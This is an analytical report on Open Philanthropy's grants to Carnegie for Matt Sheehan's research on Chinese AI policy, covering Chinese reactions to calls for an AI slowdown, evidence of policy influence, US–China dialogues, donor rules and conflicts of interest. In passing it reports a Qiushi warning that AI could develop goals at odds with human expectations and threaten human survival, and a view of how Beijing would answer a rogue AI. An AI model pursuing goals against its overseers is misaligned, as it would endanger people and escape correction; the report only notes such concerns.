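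ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) reports that a co-founder of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, predicted China would match Anthropic's Mythos model before the end of the year. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul safety commitments. It now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), which makes it more urgent to establish what those commitments require in practice.

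### Chinese reactions to a slowdown

In June and July 2026, executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave this some coverage, but the government did not react until after 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Amodei wrote that America's ability to slow down depended on its lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. To preserve that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", the practice of training a model on another model's outputs.

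A foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Some observers concluded that China had rejected any cooperation on safety. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) disputes this, arguing that much of the Chinese technology and policy community is sceptical of a slowdown but has not rejected it.

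Someone who rejects a slowdown on geopolitical grounds will refuse it on any terms, but a sceptic who doubts the proposer's motives or thinks the plan unworkable might change position if the terms improved or each side could check the other's compliance.

Sheehan and Zhuang report that Chinese state media mostly attacked what Amodei had written about China and barely discussed the merits of slowing down. Editorials presented his plan as a way to hold back Chinese companies and then write global safety rules without China. They also accused American companies of using China to justify export controls, runaway spending and regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. The Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) fits this description. The experts it quotes saw containment of China as the shared aim of Americans on both sides of the debate.

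The official silence in June and July is also consistent with this, since Beijing objected only when a proposal came with an attack on the party. But the silence doesn't show that Beijing was open to the idea, because the government may have thought the earlier statements too minor to answer.

Sheehan and Zhuang found that, outside state media, much of the technology and business press coverage was fairly factual. Reporters tracked the executives' positions and described the different camps. Sceptics questioned Amodei's motives or the feasibility of his plan, much as American sceptics did. This is reasonable evidence against a uniform rejection, but press coverage may not accurately reflect what policymakers think.

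The most favourable evidence comes from private conversations in which, Sheehan and Zhuang report, "some influential members of China's AI policy community" expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in a slowdown as one response. If the report is accurate, at least some influential people in China would consider a slowdown. It doesn't show how common the view is, or whether anyone with power to decide shares it, and Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing". People who discuss AI risk with researchers from an American think tank are probably more worried and more internationally minded than their colleagues, and they may also want to seem cooperative. Sheehan's interviews about food-delivery rules were also anonymous, but he could compare them with a finished regulation, whereas China has no policy on slowing AI to compare these conversations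 with.

Public statements since then have been less encouraging. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions based on "one concern or another". Gao's 2021 paper was among Sheehan's first examples of Chinese concern. He has not necessarily changed his mind, since by 2024 he was describing human-level AI as a distant possibility. But his remarks show that a scientist can take catastrophic risk seriously and still oppose a slowdown, so concern about the risk is only weak evidence of support for slowing down.

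After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that neither side agreed to slow anything. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. The American government's position is therefore at least as much of an obstacle to a slowdown as China's.

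### Sincere concern, diplomacy or competition

Several analysts doubt that Chinese safety statements mean what Western readers hope. Colville (2024) introduced an interview with Sheehan by suggesting that official Chinese attitudes might be at a turning point. Ten months later, *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), from the same outlet, China Media Project, named Sheehan among those who see Chinese and Western views converging and argued instead that the two differ fundamentally.

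The ambiguity of *anquan* explains part of this disagreement. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that China has treated model safety mainly as protecting the regime. One of their examples is a safety benchmark from CAICT that tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims. CAICT is a founding member of CnAISDA, so an organisation that helps represent China on catastrophic risk also counts political censorship as safety.

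Wong and Fedasiuk also see a commercial motive. If other countries adopted Chinese standards, Chinese companies could export their models more easily and American companies would face higher costs. China would gain diplomatically even if its engagement were mostly for show.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives a more hopeful reading. MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, collected official statements in favour of international safety measures, including Xi's 2023 initiative and the Bletchley Declaration. Because these are diplomatic texts, they are weak evidence against the view that China's concern is merely diplomatic.

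Sheehan and Singer have a better reply, because they rely on a document written mainly for use inside China. The CAC released Framework 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, and China promoted a different initiative at the United Nations meetings a week later. Chinese standards bodies had already acted on the first version. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge contrary evidence, including an official English translation and the drafters' statement that the first version served Xi's global initiative. Their account of the framework's audience is convincing on balance, but it is less convincing as proof of China's priorities, since they also conclude that China gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

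In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk yet in so authoritative an outlet. The warning seems unlikely to have been meant only for foreigners, since it appeared in a party journal. But the article was published days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so diplomacy may have affected the timing, and it did not call for slowing down.

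The two views are partly compatible. Singer and colleagues agree with the sceptics that Beijing supported CnAISDA largely to gain international influence, and Sheehan had allowed for the same motive at Bletchley. Officials may also be sincerely concerned about the danger and still believe they can handle it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes Beijing's likely response to a rogue AI as cutting the power, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. The circuit breakers in Framework 2.0 reflect similar confidence.

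Sheehan proposed a harder test in 2024, asking whether China would require developers to evaluate their models for severe risks or give a safety institute real authority. The rules on AI companions do neither, and CnAISDA's founders gave it no such authority.

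## Evidence of policy influence, and questions of independence

There is good evidence that people noticed Sheehan's research and a little evidence that government officials used it. No public source documents a policy change that resulted from it, so the grants' effect can be assessed only by asking whether the research itself would have happened without them.

### Attention and official use

Sheehan's July 2023 paper on how China makes its AI rules seems to have attracted the most attention. The Wire China (2023), a news magazine, interviewed him about his work that August. The Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, another policy institute, printed an adapted version of the paper. The online casebook *AI and the Law* includes the original as a reading, on the grounds that China and the European Union are the two poles of AI regulation. Journalists and teachers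 evidently found the paper useful, but this doesn't show that officials read it.

The clearest example in a government record is from April 2026, when Chan submitted written testimony to the U.S. House select committee on China. He argued that Chinese laboratories' progress did not come only from copying American models. He supported this with a chart of Chinese researchers' share of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and cited a 2025 Carnegie paper by Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang as its source. This is a modest form of official use, because a witness chose the source, not a member of Congress. The paper is also about where researchers work, not how governments regulate AI, so it is less closely linked to the second grant than the articles on Chinese rules are. Other citations probably exist.

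Some official citations of Sheehan are too old to be evidence that the grants influenced policy. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, delivered its final report in March 2021, so any work of Sheehan's that it cited predates the first grant by at least a year.

Private briefings are harder to assess because they usually leave no public record, though Carnegie publicises some of them. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Report* (2024), its nuclear scholar Tong Zhao briefed officials who were preparing to meet Chinese counterparts, and its Indian centre helped develop a biotechnology initiative that the American and Indian governments then adopted in a joint factsheet. Carnegie describes Sheehan's work in much less detail, as "addressing competing and unharmonized standards" on AI and data, and mentions no resulting policy. Because Carnegie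 wrote the report partly for donors, it had every reason to include a policy success, so the omission is mild evidence that it had no comparable result from his project to publicise in 2024.

### Unofficial talks with China

A think tank can also influence policy through Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, held alongside or in place of official diplomacy. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior American official who took part in one series said that AI probably would not have been among the results of the November 2023 summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping without such talks. Former officials describe the discussions to their old colleagues, who become comfortable enough with a subject to recommend it to their leaders. The American team had met Pentagon officials before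 its May 2024 session in Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards.

That account of how the talks work is plausible, but it comes from an anonymous participant with a stake in the talks' reputation. The series dealt mainly with military AI, and the article does not mention Carnegie.

Tech Policy Press gives similar credit to a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, has held with Tsinghua University since 2019. It says those meetings helped prepare the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) presents the dialogue as a place to explore issues before governments have settled their positions.

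Analysts disagree about what the Geneva talks achieved. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wrote that the talks made no meaningful progress because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the talks with a later agreement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

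Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted twelve Track II (unofficial) dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk. With so many under way, evidence that such talks matter in general is little help in judging the effect of any one of them.

Carnegie's own US–China dialogue on AI had a different sponsor. Carnegie credits Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, with supporting it in 2024. Carnegie's staff list describes Singer, not Sheehan, as a convener of Track II talks. If Sheehan took part, Open Philanthropy's money may have covered some of his time, but both grants were for research. The dialogue therefore cannot simply be counted as a result of the grants.

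### The official dialogue of 2026

The dialogue that the White House announced in September 2026 began with a summit in Beijing that May, where Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI after a two-year break. Singer published his recommendations on 13 May, just before the leaders met. He wanted talks limited to extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them, and opposed any deal that traded chip access for safety promises. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, which is close to what Singer had proposed.

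The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. AI was already on the summit's agenda when Singer wrote, and other people were making the same suggestions. On 12 May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had called for technical exchanges on safety evaluation. She also proposed that the two governments set up a way to communicate about AI incidents. They later agreed to do so, although this was not among Singer's recommendations. Bessent credited Trump with ordering the dialogue.

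On 23 July 2026, Sheehan published *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, which proposed "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Talks would help both countries test their models better and give each some idea of the other's safeguards. As an example of something worth sharing even with an adversary, he imagined a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. As in 2024, he did not expect binding agreements.

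The July article could have affected the agenda, but it came two months too late to affect the decision to hold talks. Sheehan does not claim to have influenced either. No source documents a link between the grants and the official dialogue.

The policy change is also small so far. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reported that the White House expected the next exchange by November, and on 10 November Bessent was still describing the incident channel as a plan. Prescott (2026), a Carnegie scholar in a different programme from Sheehan and Singer, suggested in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that people might remember the summit as "a fatal blunder".

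### Carnegie's other AI donors

If someone did trace a policy change to Carnegie's work on AI, several donors could claim some of the credit. The amounts below cover the year ending June 2024, except Packard's.

| Donor | Amount | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $1 million | Initiatives and dialogues on AI policy |
| Tides Foundation | $1 million to $2 million | Initiatives and dialogues on AI policy |
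| Google | $550,000 to $1 million | Technology and International Affairs Program; corporate membership |
| OpenAI | $100,000 to $250,000 | Technology and International Affairs Program |
| Schmidt Futures | $25,000 to $100,000 | Asia Program, including the US–China AI dialogue |
| David and Lucile Packard Foundation | $200,000 (2025) | Research on AI's benefits and risks for democracy |

Some of this money may not have gone to AI. The Technology and International Affairs Program also works on cyber threats and biotechnology, and Carnegie does not break down the Google and OpenAI gifts by subject. Carnegie lists the Packard Foundation among the programme's million-dollar donors, but the foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* describes a 2023 grant of $1,125,000 as general support plus money for three other programmes. Packard's only grant specifically for AI came in 2025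 and was unrelated to China.

Shared funding makes it hard to divide credit among donors, even for a single paper. Open Philanthropy might pay part of Sheehan's salary while another donor supports his co-author or pays for their trip to interview Chinese experts. A grant for one project can also free Carnegie's general funds for something else.

The other donors also make it harder to guess what would have happened without Open Philanthropy. They were willing to pay for AI research at Carnegie, so one of them might have taken its place. But about 94% of the cash and other financial contributions Carnegie recorded in the year to June 2024 came with donor restrictions. Some of those restrictions probably concern timing or the endowment, but they still limit Carnegie's freedom to fund a project that has no sponsor. Sheehan had begun writing about Chinese AI rules before the first grant, so without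 it he would probably have produced less, or worked more slowly, rather than stopped.

### What Carnegie's donor rules cover

Carnegie's rules bar donors from approving drafts, selecting a project's participants, or influencing findings and recommendations. It also refuses gifts if the donor demands something in return, including any gift that resembles a fee for a service. Outsiders cannot check how strictly Carnegie applies these rules, but there is no public sign that Open Philanthropy broke them. Open Philanthropy's grant entries name Sheehan as the project's leader, but Carnegie, rather than Open Philanthropy, probably proposed him.

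Under the rules, donors can choose which subjects to fund. During the first grant, however, Sheehan wrote mostly about online content, labour and how the Chinese bureaucracy works. These subjects are only loosely related to the catastrophic risks that interested Open Philanthropy most, which suggests that the funder did not direct the research closely.

His later work matches the funder's priorities more closely. He turned to frontier AI risk in August 2024, about a month after Open Philanthropy opened the call that led to the second grant. The money may have encouraged this change, but governments had already held two international summits on AI safety, and a specialist on Chinese AI policy had good reason to follow the debate anyway. The funder's interests don't seem to have determined his conclusions, since he has repeatedly reported evidence that Chinese officials put development ahead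 of safety.

### Holden Karnofsky's move to Carnegie

The closest personal link between the funder and Carnegie is Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy who later directed its AI strategy. He left in 2024 to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and that confusion about this had become a problem. He wanted to get away from the power of giving out money, and thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if his role were clearer, especially as his wife was president of a major AI company. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being".

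Carnegie appealed to him partly because it was outside his usual network. He also praised its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for taking the largest AI risks seriously, and mentioned Sheehan, calling China's AI ecosystem "an especially crucial topic".

Karnofsky's wife is Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. One reader of the announcement guessed that he might be among the ten people with the most to lose financially from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell or give away all her Anthropic shares, partly because they carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim impartiality even if she did. He conceded "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and left readers to decide how much weight to give it. In his defence, he said that he would have no authority over grants at Carnegie and that the policies he favoured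 would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, three months before Open Philanthropy recommended the second grant to Carnegie.

Carnegie probably applied for that grant in late 2024, when Karnofsky, one of its visiting scholars, may still have been on Open Philanthropy's board. There is no evidence that he took part in the application or the decision, and under Open Philanthropy's usual process a board member would not be involved. The overlap is a reason for both organizations to explain how they handled it, and neither appears to have done so publicly.

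There is also no evidence that the grants paid for Karnofsky's own Carnegie papers. Both grants name Sheehan's project, whereas Karnofsky planned to study which AI capabilities could cause a catastrophe, how to detect them early and what protections they would require.

### Criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington

Politico published the best-known criticism, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, in October 2023. Its main subject was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays for technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The article also covered Open Philanthropy's grants to the research organisations RAND, CSET and the Center for a New American Security.

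Academics quoted in the article objected mainly to the effect on priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, dismissed the focus as "speculative science fiction" and complained that much of the influence was hidden. Both thought requiring licences for advanced AI, which some Open Philanthropy grantees supported, would protect the leading companies from competition. Moskovitz invested in one of those companies, Anthropic, in 2021.

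Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. He denied that money motivated the organisation, and Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that licensing rules would burden only companies rich enough to build the most dangerous systems, giving start-ups an advantage. He and the critics may both be partly right, because a licence that applies only to the most expensive models costs today's leaders money but also makes it more expensive to catch up with them.

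The think tanks defended their independence much as Carnegie does. RAND cited strict guidelines against funder influence, and CSET said it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. These statements address the charge that donors dictate findings, but not Raji's complaint about which subjects receive the money.

In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) summarised the Politico investigation as showing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Later coverage looked at other parts of its network. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* returned to Horizon, while Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* covered funding for journalism. Semafor also described how supporters of faster AI development had worked to publicise such connections, so some of the scrutiny is part of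 a political fight.

Politico's investigation does not name Carnegie, and the later articles are about different grants. Much of the criticism also fits Sheehan's project poorly. The grants did not place anyone in a government office, and his early papers were about rules for AI systems already in use, the area Raji wanted to get more attention.

The complaint about disclosure fits better. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure" of where Horizon's fellows came from. Open Philanthropy published both Carnegie grants, so they were not covert, but anyone reading only Sheehan's papers would not learn that it supported his project. This matters most for the 2026 article on Chinese reactions to a slowdown, which discusses an essay by Anthropic's chief executive and appeared during a grant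 very probably financed by one of Anthropic's early investors. The article covers Chinese attacks on American AI companies at length and does not read as a defence of Anthropic, but a one-line funding note would have let readers take the connection into account.
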